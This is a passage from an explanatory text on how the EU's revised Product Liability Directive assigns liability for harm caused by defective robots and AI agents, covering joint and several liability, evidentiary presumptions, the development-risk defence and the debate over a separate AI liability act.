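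Suppose a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, causing losses of €90,000. The robot's manufacturer and the maker of its navigation software are both liable. The pedestrian can claim all €90,000 from the manufacturer, which can then ask the software maker for a share. If the software maker is bankrupt, the manufacturer bears the loss instead of the pedestrian. The two companies can argue about how to divide the bill, using the Shapley value or another method, after the pedestrian has been paid. However, a company that played a small part in the harm may have to pay for all of it because it is the only one with money.

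The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), treats software as a product and can make several businesses liable for one defect. These include the manufacturer, the maker of a defective component and, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer. A company that sells a product under its own name counts as a manufacturer, even if another company built it. EU countries must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that first reach the market or enter service on or after that date.

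When two or more of these businesses are liable for the same damage, a victim can hold them jointly and severally liable. A business that pays can seek contributions from the others under national law. However, a manufacturer that built a small software company's defective component into a larger product cannot recover from that company if their contract waived that right.

The directive also covers harm that a product defect and a third party caused together. The third party's role does not reduce what a liable business owes the victim, though the victim's own fault can. If one company's defective agent and another company's carelessness together injured someone, the agent's manufacturer might have to pay the full amount.

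Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect, the link or both once the victim shows they are likely. The business can then try to disprove them. The directive does not define "causal link", so it does not settle cases where either of two defects would have been enough to cause the harm.

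This closes part of Matthias's gap, because a victim does not have to show that anyone was at fault. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale and its foreseeable interactions with other products. The family of the child hurt by the robot pet could therefore have a good claim. But a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defense. This defense could reopen the gap for a machine whose behavior nobody could foresee.

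The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses. The executive stuck on the 34th floor could not use it to claim for the missed meeting, nor could the company claim for its agent's overspending. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses from its AI agent, which the directive does not cover.

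Joint and several liability removes the need to divide responsibility, but only between parties who are already liable. If 1,500 shopping agents disrupt a market and none of them is defective, victims have nobody to sue under the directive. A company that only uses another company's agent is not normally liable under the directive, though other national laws may apply.

The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability act in October 2026, while a leading center-right member argued that the EU's AI Act was enough. One of the Greens wants the new act to cover testing and development. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, writes that recent incidents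 with AI agents have intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm during testing. The Product Liability Directive may not help in such cases, because it exempts manufacturers that prove they had not placed the product on the market or put it into service.
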